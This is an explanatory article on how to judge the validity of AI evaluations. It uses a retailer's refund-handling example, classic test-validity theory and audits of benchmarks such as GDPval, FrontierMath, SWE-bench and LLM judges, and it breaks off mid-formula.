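# Validity of application-specific AI evaluations compared with general capability benchmarks

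## What it means for an AI evaluation to be valid

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A developer, buyer or government agency gives the system a set of tasks, scores its answers and draws a conclusion from the score. The evaluation is valid to the extent that the score supports the conclusion. Most of the vocabulary for judging validity comes from psychology and education, where researchers have argued for about a century over what examinations, intelligence tests and hiring tests show about the people who take them.

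A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. It is a general capability benchmark when readers take the score as evidence of broad knowledge, reasoning or intelligence. An application-specific evaluation tests whether a system does one defined job under the conditions in which people will use it.

Suppose an online retailer wants a language model to handle refund requests. For each request, the model must read the customer's message and the order record, apply the shop's written policy, and grant the refund, refuse it or pass the case to a member of staff. The retailer could start from a public leaderboard, which ranks models on general capability benchmarks such as exam questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Or it could take several hundred of its own closed cases, ask experienced staff to agree on the right outcome for each, and run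 the candidate models on them. The leaderboard is free and covers every well-known model, while testing on past cases takes staff time and covers only one job in one shop. If one model leads the leaderboard and another does better on the past cases, the retailer has to work out what conclusions each score supports.

### Validity belongs to the claim

Testing specialists would consider it incomplete to ask whether a leaderboard is a valid test, because validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the definition that three American professional associations agreed on in 2014, in which validity is how far "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use of the test. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), likewise describes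 validation as weighing the plausibility of claims based on scores. One test can therefore have high validity for one purpose and low validity for another, a point that Shepard traces back to a 1951 textbook.

Claims based on the retailer's leaderboard differ in how far they go beyond the scores. The claim that model A answers exam questions more accurately than model B nearly restates the score. The claim that model A reasons better goes further, and the claim that it will refund the right customers goes further still, as the leaderboard contains no refund requests. The past cases are good evidence about refunds but hardly any evidence about reasoning in general.

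The phrase "validated benchmark" gives little information. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for people who test health professionals, points out that the label shows only that somebody has collected evidence. It doesn't show whether the evidence was favourable or which setting it applied to.

### From an answer to a decision

Kane's remedy is to write the claim out as an argument. The evaluator lists every inference between the observed answers and the intended decision, states the assumptions behind each one, and looks for evidence on the assumptions most likely to fail. Cook and Hatala explain four inferences that Kane commonly uses (scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision), and the refund test needs all of them.

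Scoring turns an answer into a mark. Suppose a model writes that it has issued a £40 refund, but the payment record shows no refund. A marker who reads only the message will count this as a success. Evidence that the scoring is sound includes how the retailer wrote and tested its marking rules, how the markers were trained, and checks that two markers working separately give the same answer the same mark.

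Generalization is the inference from the marks on these particular cases to skill at the kind of refund cases the test covers. To support it, the retailer needs to know how it drew the cases, how many it drew, and whether a second draw would have produced a similar score.

Closed cases are tidier than live ones, in which customers write back, attach photographs, omit awkward details and sometimes lie. Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the test to performance in use, and the best evidence for it is a comparison of test scores with results from a live trial. Cook and Hatala likewise observe that teachers seldom care how a trainee performs on a medical simulator, only how the trainee will perform on patients.

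The last step is the decision whether to buy the model. A model that gets 96% of requests right may still be a bad purchase if the other 4% include the most expensive mistakes, or if the present staff do better. The retailer needs evidence about what errors cost, how well the alternatives perform and what happens to customers after a wrong refusal. *The interpretation-use argument*, another guide for medical educators, quotes Kane's warning that he meant the four inferences "as examples and not as a checklist". For example, a retailer that plans to have staff approve every decision also needs to support the inference from the model's draft to the approved reply.

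AI evaluations tend to focus on technical performance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance, only 30% included any human-centred evaluation, and 15% did both.

Kane treats such an argument as no stronger than its weakest link. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, raises a prior question, which is whether the links join up at all. Different people usually carry out the studies, on different objects. The leaderboard tested a bare model on exam questions, whereas the retailer will run that model with its own instructions and order database, and with a member of staff checking the drafts. Imagine that one study relates leaderboard scores to the rate of wrong drafts, and another measures how many wrong drafts staff catch. It is natural to multiply the two results together. Write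 B for the leaderboard score, D for the state of the draft (right or wrong) and Z for a wrong decision reaching the customer. The quantity the retailer wants, summed over the possible states of the draft, is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

The study of drafts gives P(D | B), the probability of a draft's state given the leaderboard score. The study of staff gives P(Z | D), the probability that staff will catch an error given the state of the draft, but combining the two results requires P(Z | D, B). Unless the differences between them happen to cancel, P(Z | D) can replace P(Z | D, B) only if the leaderboard score carries no further information about whether staff will catch an error once the state of the draft is known.

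Invented numbers show how that can go wrong. Two models each handle 1,000 requests. The model that leads the leaderboard drafts 50 wrong decisions and its rival drafts 100. Staff catch 120 of the 150, or 80%. If they caught 80% of each model's errors, 10 wrong decisions would reach customers from the leader and 20 from the rival. But suppose the leader's errors are fluent misreadings of the policy, and staff catch only 25 of them, while the rival's are blunders, and staff catch 95. Then 25 wrong decisions reach customers from the leader and 5 from the rival. The retailer has picked the worse system even though both studies were accurate.

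Reynolds's original version of this example is about lawyers reviewing AI-drafted memos, and legal software also provides a real case of a missing link. Vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools retrieved their material from trusted databases. Nobody had published observations linking this design to the answers the finished products gave lawyers. When Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested the products, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

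The retailer can avoid this problem by measuring wrong decisions in its own cases after staff review, which lets it judge the whole procedure without assuming anything about the leaderboard. Reynolds calls this replacement and distinguishes it from confirmation, because a good result on the retailer's own cases does not support the broader claim based on the leaderboard. To learn whether leaderboard scores predict how well models decide refunds, the retailer would have to test several models, since one model alone offers no comparison.

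### The kinds of validity

The names for the different kinds of validity evidence go back to a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained and defended the committee's main innovation, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

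Content validity is the degree to which test items represent the whole range of work or skill that the claim covers. According to Cronbach and Meehl, testers establish it by defining a universe of items and sampling systematically within it. For the retailer, that universe is the refund requests it expects to receive, including the disputed and fraudulent ones that staff find tedious to mark.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a criterion, meaning an outcome outside the test, or performance on tasks left out of the test. The evaluator gives the test, measures the outcome later and computes a correlation. The test does not have to resemble the job. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether workers can manipulate wooden blocks, but a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a leaderboard of exam questions could have predictive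 validity for the retailer if higher-ranked models made fewer refund errors.

Often there is neither a satisfactory criterion nor a universe of items that everyone accepts. A construct is the unobserved quality that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or skill at handling refunds. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that quality. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might equally measure academic ambition. The investigator therefore looks further and finds that scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established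 anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The investigator rejects the ambition interpretation because it predicted a different pattern of correlations.

Later writers call the two halves of that pattern convergent and discriminant validity. Tests of the same construct should agree, and they should agree more than tests of different constructs. Two tests of how well models follow a retailer's policy should rank the models similarly. If either ranking matches the results of a test of elegant prose just as closely, the retailer may be measuring elegance. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It notes that hardly any existing benchmark has been validated, so a new benchmark may agree with an old one even though both are poor measures. Bean and colleagues (2025) documented weaknesses in construct validity across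 445 language-model benchmarks.

Before any of this, a test-maker has to define the construct. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a broad background concept, the explicit definition a test-maker derives from it, the instrument, and the individual measurements. According to the paper, AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. A retailer that did this would collect test cases before deciding whether "good at refunds" means following the policy to the letter or keeping reasonable customers happy, and the same reply can deserve different marks under those two definitions.

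By the 1990s, test publishers seemed able to choose whichever of the separate kinds of validity suited them. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued for a single concept, under which content, prediction and everything else count as evidence about what a score means. Messick also named two ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a test of refund decisions would if it included no fraudulent claims. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the scores. If the refund test marks a correct decision wrong because the model misplaced a comma, the score partly measures punctuation. Irrelevant factors can also make scores too high. Messick's example is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well. The AI counterpart is contamination, the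 presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. People can mistake it for validity because a steady score looks trustworthy. If the retailer builds its test entirely from cases where customers returned unworn shoes within a week, with the receipt, a model might score 97% on Monday, on Tuesday and again a month later. The test would be highly reliable, but nearly useless for predicting how the model will treat a customer whose parcel arrived damaged while she was abroad. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically under-covering the construct it is meant to measure.

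Poor reliability, however, reduces validity. If one model's score varies between 85% and 95% from run to run, a single result of 91% gives the retailer no reason to prefer it to a rival that scored 89%. Repeating the test and averaging the scores will solve this problem, but it won't make up for a test that has no cases involving damaged parcels.

### The quarrel over consequences

Specialists still disagree about whether the effects of using a test are part of its validity. Court rulings have shaped this dispute as much as academic papers have. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory impact on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to performance in those jobs. The court held that Congress required tests to "measure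 the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The distinction between application-specific evaluations and general capability benchmarks is nearly the same, with a model in place of the person.

Shepard recounts the case to defend a broad definition of validity. Teachers, judges and parents who hear that a test is valid take this to mean that it is fit for its purpose, and Shepard argues that experts who taught the public the word cannot later adopt a narrower meaning. Messick also counts consequences as an aspect of construct validity, but treats harm as a measurement problem only when it comes from a defect in the test, and as a problem of social policy when the score is accurate.

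In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that what test scores mean should be treated separately from whether they should be used for a particular purpose. Evidence on one question cannot make up for missing evidence on the other. Proof that a biology exam measures knowledge of biology does not settle whether schools should withhold diplomas from those who fail it. Cook and Hatala draw a different lesson than Cizek does from the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. They note that it is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that often does not help. They conclude that consequences matter to a test's worth. Cizek uses the same example to show that whether a raised reading indicates cancer is a separate question from what follows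 from treatment.

Suppose the retailer's chosen model refuses exactly the requests it should, but some customers resent being refused by a machine and stop buying. Cizek would call the score valid but its use unjustified, while Shepard would say the validity argument had failed. Neither would let the retailer adopt the model on its score alone, and under either vocabulary the lost customers are evidence against adopting it, so much of their disagreement is about terminology. Cizek's separation of a score's meaning from its use does have one practical merit for AI, because different parties hold the evidence on each. The developer can study what the score means, but only the retailer will see how customers respond to the refusals.

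### Whether a benchmark can stand for general ability

The retailer can list the kinds of refund request it receives, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite benchmark can represent general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. The rooms hold odd assortments of objects, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

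Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of language tasks. Researchers came to treat high scores on these as milestones towards general visual or linguistic ability. But the designers largely gathered what was available, rather than choosing material based on an account of what seeing or understanding language involves. A high score therefore shows success on one particular collection. Raji and colleagues accept that a suite can show that a model generalises across the tasks in it, but they deny that this justifies a claim about everything outside it. They do not think adding more tasks would help.

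The argument rests on two objections, that benchmarks are finite and that their tasks are not drawn from a defined population. The second is stronger. A poll of a thousand voters is also finite, but it supports a claim about millions because the pollster can identify the population of voters and sample from it at random. Content validity likewise requires a defined universe of tasks, and without one, adding a hundred tasks does not make a benchmark representative. Reynolds supports this point with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's observation that the same evidence always fits several incompatible generalisations. A model's success on a legal benchmark fits "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions when someone supplies the documents" equally well, and more questions of the same type will never show which is correct.

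*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that no set of problems with known answers could demonstrate generality, because generality includes innovating in ways nobody anticipated. This is a fair objection to tests with an answer key, but it does not apply to trials on problems that no one has yet solved.

The reply to Raji and colleagues begins with Cronbach and Meehl's observation that people who use tests in practice need "constructs of some generality" to predict anything new. A counsellor, for example, has to forecast behaviour in circumstances for which no correlation exists. The retailer is in the same position, because next year it may sell furniture or rewrite its policy, and its past cases cover neither. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds a statistical argument. Users care whether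 a system can do mathematics in general, and many separate imperfect measurements should give a better estimate of that ability than any one mathematics benchmark.

Averaging, though, removes only the errors that tests do not share. If every benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, or if all of them have leaked into the training data, the average has the same flaw. Kearns's own results also suggest that the dominant factor in standard statistical models of benchmark scores is a stand-in for model size, so what many benchmarks measure in common may not be the ability they are named for.

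Benchmark scores can support claims of limited generality, such as "this model answers new questions of this type, in these subjects, more accurately than that one." Such a claim specifies which questions it covers, and anyone can check it with fresh ones. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) denies that capability benchmarks can characterise broader abilities, even in aggregate, but grants that scores often predict results on similar test sets for the same task. These predictions hold regularly enough that a failed one can be a sign of contamination. Broader claims need predictive evidence. Researchers have found a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in models' scores across benchmarks, but a retailer would still need to know whether it predicts how well a model handles refunds.

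## Whether the test tasks represent the work

A refund test built from past cases has content validity only if those cases represent the requests the retailer will receive. A few hundred cases from the most convenient folder may not, so the retailer has to work out what the job consists of before choosing cases.

### From the job to the test cases

Designing an application-specific evaluation starts with describing which decisions the model will make, which records it can see and when it must hand a case to staff. The next step is to list the tasks within the job and the conditions under which they come up. Deciding on a refund can involve checking the order date against the policy, looking at photographs of damage, noticing that a customer has made the same claim three times this year, and asking for whatever the customer left out. The conditions include missing order numbers, messages in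 broken English and the rush after Christmas.

These tasks should not all make up the same share of the test. The retailer can set each type's share by counting how often it occurs in its records and estimating what a mistake costs. It then draws cases at random within each type, since staff who choose by hand may pick the cases they remember best. If one request in fifty involves suspected fraud, a random draw of 200 requests will contain only about four such cases, so the retailer should draw more of them and give each one less weight when it calculates the average.

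People who handle refunds every day, and who did not build the test, should check whether each case is realistic and whether the test leaves anything out. Omissions are easy to overlook because every case can be realistic even if none involves fraud.

The weights can decide which model wins. Suppose model A gets 95% of routine cases right but only 50% of disputed ones, while model B gets 85% and 75%. If r is the share of requests that are routine, then

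overall accuracy = r × routine accuracy + (1 − r) × disputed accuracy

A leads B by 86% to 83% in a shop where 80% of requests are routine, but B leads by 79% to 68% where only 40% are routine. They score equally when about 71% (5/7) of requests are routine. A test with equal numbers of routine and disputed cases would put B ahead by 80% to 72.5%, which would mislead the first shop.

The cost of mistakes can reverse the result again. For every 1,000 requests in the first shop, A makes 40 mistakes on routine cases and 100 on disputed ones, while B makes 120 and 50. A makes fewer mistakes in total, but B's mistakes cost less overall if a mistake on a disputed case costs more than 1.6 times as much as one on a routine case. That could easily happen if customers tend to dispute expensive orders.

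Businesses handle different mixes of cases, so no single set of weights suits them all. When a benchmark reports only one average, that score reflects the mix its designers chose. Readers can apply their own weights if the benchmark reports a separate score for each type of case.

### How much work the existing benchmarks cover

To cover the whole economy, researchers usually take their tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In October 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data and tests for AI developers, used O\*NET to estimate how much American work existing benchmarks represent.

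For *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor chose 29 benchmarks that ask a model to carry out work rather than answer questions about it, that resemble common business tasks, and that the best models have not yet mastered. It required at least 25 public items from each, except for its own APEX benchmarks, whose private items it could read. It capped the number of benchmarks for each family of jobs because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering and research. A language model read every item and tagged it with all the O\*NET tasks it seemed to match. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five items match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

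By that rule, the 29 benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations, or 23%. The figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the work. Sixteen of the 22 job families contain a covered occupation, but only 924 of the 18,797 individual tasks, or about 5%, have five matching items. A covered occupation has on average between four and five covered tasks, while O\*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation. Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

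A task can count as covered even if the test items leave out large parts of it. One of the tasks O\*NET lists for lawyers is drawing up and checking legal documents, such as wills, patent applications and contracts. Five items about contracts would be enough to count it as covered. The five-item rule prevents one stray match from counting, but it doesn't ensure that the items span the task or that a good score on them means good work.

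Other features of the method push the estimates down. Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list of benchmarks will understate coverage by an amount it cannot easily determine, and that leaving out benchmarks that models have mastered may hide coverage of easier tasks. Human experts checked the language model's tags only on the APEX benchmarks. The figure for working hours also relies on another language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task, so it is much less reliable than the count of occupations, which is itself provisional.

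Mercor also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells evaluation data and gains customers if companies conclude that most jobs lack a good test. According to Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI*, the top five AI labs use its services. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that every job will need its own AI agents and offers to evaluate them for businesses.

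*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) had already found a similar imbalance, using the mapping method that Mercor later followed. The researchers mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act step by step in a browser, a desktop or another interactive environment) to fields of work. Two people checked 90 items, and agreement among them and the language model used for the mapping was about 90%. The benchmarks concentrated on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the items and legal work for 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital.

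Mercor counts five of seven legal occupations as covered, while law makes up only 0.3% of the academic study's 19,179 items. These findings are compatible, because 0.3% is still nearly 60 items, which can satisfy Mercor's five-item rule several times over. A field can therefore pass Mercor's threshold and still have very little influence on an average across all benchmarks.

Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a large total wage bill, and suggests that developers are starting with the biggest labour markets. For example, benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues think convenience matters more than economic value, because designers favour work with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Mercor's data are less suited to testing that explanation,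 because its cap on benchmarks per job family removes much of the excess of programming tasks. Convenience would also explain why a retailer should expect few disputed refunds in public benchmarks, since experienced staff may disagree on the right answer.

O\*NET is itself an incomplete list. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built task lists for six occupations from interviews with workers. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that interviews with 132 people found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. But the new lists matched only 75% of the tasks in O\*NET and 72.5% of the activities in job advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). A retailer would do well to compare its written job description with its case records and with what staff say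 they do.

### How GDPval chose its tasks

OpenAI's GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks in the academic study, despite having only 220 public tasks. To choose the tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations that earned the most in total wages. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

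To decide whether an occupation was mostly digital, they had a language model label each of its O\*NET tasks as digital or not. They weighted each task by the average of its O\*NET ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations in which digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. All 1,320 tasks in the full set went through at least three human reviews. In one of these, someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative and whether a colleague could do it with the material supplied.

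This is close to the procedure for the refund test, except at the weighting step. The frequency ratings helped decide which occupations to include but not how much each task counts. The public set has five tasks for every occupation, so a large occupation carries no more weight in the average than a small one. Readers can partly correct for this because Patwardhan and colleagues report results by occupation. It is harder to correct for how serious the errors are. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, but in the main score each of these counts the same as a usable report that was slightly worse than the human's.

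Reviewers gave GDPval's public tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but those tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the paper counts, or 14%. These results can both be true because the reviewers rated each task separately. Coverage is higher for broader categories, at 26 of 41 work activities, and the claim that GDPval represents most kinds of work activity relies on categories this broad.

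The benchmark also leaves out many conditions of real work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual labour and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. The model receives full instructions and delivers its work once, without asking questions. In one experiment the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Scores on the standard version therefore probably overstate how well a model would do when a manager gives it a vague request.

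GDPval is weighted toward long tasks, so its average may understate how well models would do in a job made up of many quick ones. An automated screen flagged submissions that looked too simple, such as five minutes' work, and the median public task takes a professional five hours. Models did best against the experts on tasks of under two hours.

Retail is one of GDPval's nine sectors, but the retailer would still learn little from the benchmark about how well a model handles refunds. A refund request may take a few minutes and involve a customer's personal details, the shop's own software and an exchange of messages. Some GDPval tasks include customer-support conversations, but the model works from them as source material and does not take part in them. A model that summarises complaints well might fail to ask a customer for a photograph.

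Changing the tasks can also change how models rank. Mercor publishes 2026 scores on the original GDPval tasks and on its own extended version. On the original, Grok 4.6 scores 86.0% and Claude Fable 5 scores 78.6%. On the extended version, Fable 5 leads with 65.3% to Grok 4.6's 61.8%. The new tasks may be harder or cover different work, or developers may have trained their models on the public ones. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

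### Searching benchmarks for a particular use

Few buyers have time to read tens of thousands of test items to see whether any resemble their work. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for this purpose. A user describes a use case in ordinary words, and the tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for matches.

To start the search, a language model writes several sample test items for the stated use, because a description such as "handling refund disputes" may share few words with a good test of it. The tool then converts the sample items and the benchmark items into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the benchmark items nearest to the samples. Finally, a language model removes obviously irrelevant results. The search takes about five seconds.

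Ten people who work with language technology checked the results by making 4,260 relevance judgements on retrieved items. Their average ratings were close to the language model's for most kinds of query, but on queries that matched existing specialist benchmarks, their average was 0.58 and the model's was 0.88. The reviewers also often disagreed with one another, mostly over whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant. The tool is good enough to find items worth reading, but its relevance scores are approximate.

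Diddee and colleagues then used it to look for gaps in coverage. For each of 20 broad skills, they varied one detail in six ways, such as the programming language in a request to write a function. The language-model judge rated 87% of the retrieved items relevant for Python, 29% for Java and 10% for Go, another widely used language. A high "coding" score on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model writes Go. The gaps were smaller in creative writing, where the judge rated 76% of the items relevant for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction.

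These percentages describe the items the search returned, so a low figure could mean that the benchmarks contain few suitable items or that the search missed them. The researchers repeated the test with a simple keyword search and saw the same trends, which makes a fault in the original search tool less likely. The judge in this part of the study was still a language model, so the difference between 87% and 10% is more trustworthy than either number.

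The tool also showed that models can rank differently on items about the same topic. The researchers compared eight models' results on specialist benchmarks with their results on items retrieved from elsewhere for the same use. The rankings largely agreed for some uses and partly reversed for others. Models that came top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on items that required them to complete a passage about it. The first format tests knowledge of facts about gods and the second tests the ability to find a plausible next sentence, so items on the same topic can test different skills. For the same reason, a retailer that found a benchmark full of customer complaints would need to check whether the model has to write polite apologies or decide who gets a refund.

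BenchBrowser performed worst on specific practical requests. Its judge accepted 89% of the results for academic topics but only 56% for applications such as winter gardening tips, possibly because benchmarks contain few items about such applications. The tool also depends on what the user thinks to ask. A retailer that forgot to list fraudulent claims among the job's tasks would not search for them or discover that they were missing.

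## Whether the scoring counts success correctly

Once the retailer has a representative set of cases, it needs a way to mark the replies. A marking rule can fail correct replies, which makes a model's score too low, or pass bad ones, which makes it too high. If the errors shift every model's score by the same amount, the ranking is still correct even though all the scores are wrong. The retailer can then use the scores to choose between two models, but not to estimate how many customers will get the wrong decision.

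### Wrong answer keys

The simplest scoring rule compares each answer with a key, and even experts' keys contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The research group Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI, and mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

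In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promises a full human review before any new scores. An easier way to spot possible errors is to look for problems where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. On one public problem, several models gave the right answer to the question as printed, but the question contained a mistake. Models can also share a misconception, so a person still has to check.

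Wrong answer keys mostly lower scores. Strong models lose the most, because a model that can't solve a problem would have failed it anyway. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a correction to two of the hardest problems in January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved one of them and then solved the corrected version of the other, which raised its score by about four percentage points on a private set of 48 problems. Most models gained nothing. After the much larger correction in June, scores rose for all models but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

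### Tests that reject correct work

A programming task can have many right answers, so coding benchmarks usually run tests on the code instead of comparing it with an answer key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real issues, such as bug reports, in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the developers fixed it. It then writes its own fix, which has to pass tests that the model can't see.

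OpenAI had three engineers check every problem in SWE-bench Verified before releasing it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still reports material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, each of which at least six engineers reviewed. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs, so 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The full number may be higher, because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably. Tests that reject correct work are probably rare among those, but tests that are too easy to pass may not be.

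In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gave the function another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original developers had fixed at the same time.

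A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published scores had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to separate leading models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because project maintainers had accepted the original fixes. Their acceptance is a reason to trust those fixes, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept a different correct fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

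OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. One day later, an independent auditor reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable as written. OpenAI then ran its own audit and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

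The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of those tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests too shallow to catch an incomplete fix. A model could pass others only by guessing an unstated requirement or knowing the original fix from its training data. So a benchmark with many overly strict tests does not necessarily understate what models can do.

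Repairing tests can change scores much more than rankings, as it did with FrontierMath. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958.

### Tests that accept bad work

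Code can pass every test and still not be good enough for a project to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a software project) from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

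Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. With this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 points lower than their scores on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

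The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after criticism. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for the models of late 2026. METR also found that automated scores were rising about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but it considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models the analysis includes.

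METR also looked for the opposite error, in which tests reject valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this error on only one issue. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be right, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether it had. A test can be too strict even if every change that failed it was bad. METR's sample is also small, so although one issue in 27 is about 4%, the result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

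A maintainer's review is a stricter standard than a test suite, and the retailer could set up a similar review. An automatic check of the payment record would pass a correct refund even if it came with an insulting message. Staff could read a sample of the passed cases to estimate how often that happens.

### Language models as judges

Staff cannot read every reply in a large evaluation, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judges can respond to features unrelated to quality. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites research in which judges favoured longer answers and gave undue weight to citations and formatting.

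The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose the more relevant of two texts for a query, then chose again with the order reversed. Depending on the model, the preference flipped on about 24% to over 45% of pairs. In around three quarters of the flipped cases, the judge's confidence was above 95% both times. Swapping the order is therefore a useful check, but filtering out low-confidence judgements would miss most of these errors.

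To measure a judge's errors, the retailer's staff can mark a sample of replies and compare their marks with the judge's. The judge's true-pass rate is the share of correct replies that it passes, and its false-pass rate is the share of wrong replies that it passes. The pass rate the retailer observes is a mixture of the two:

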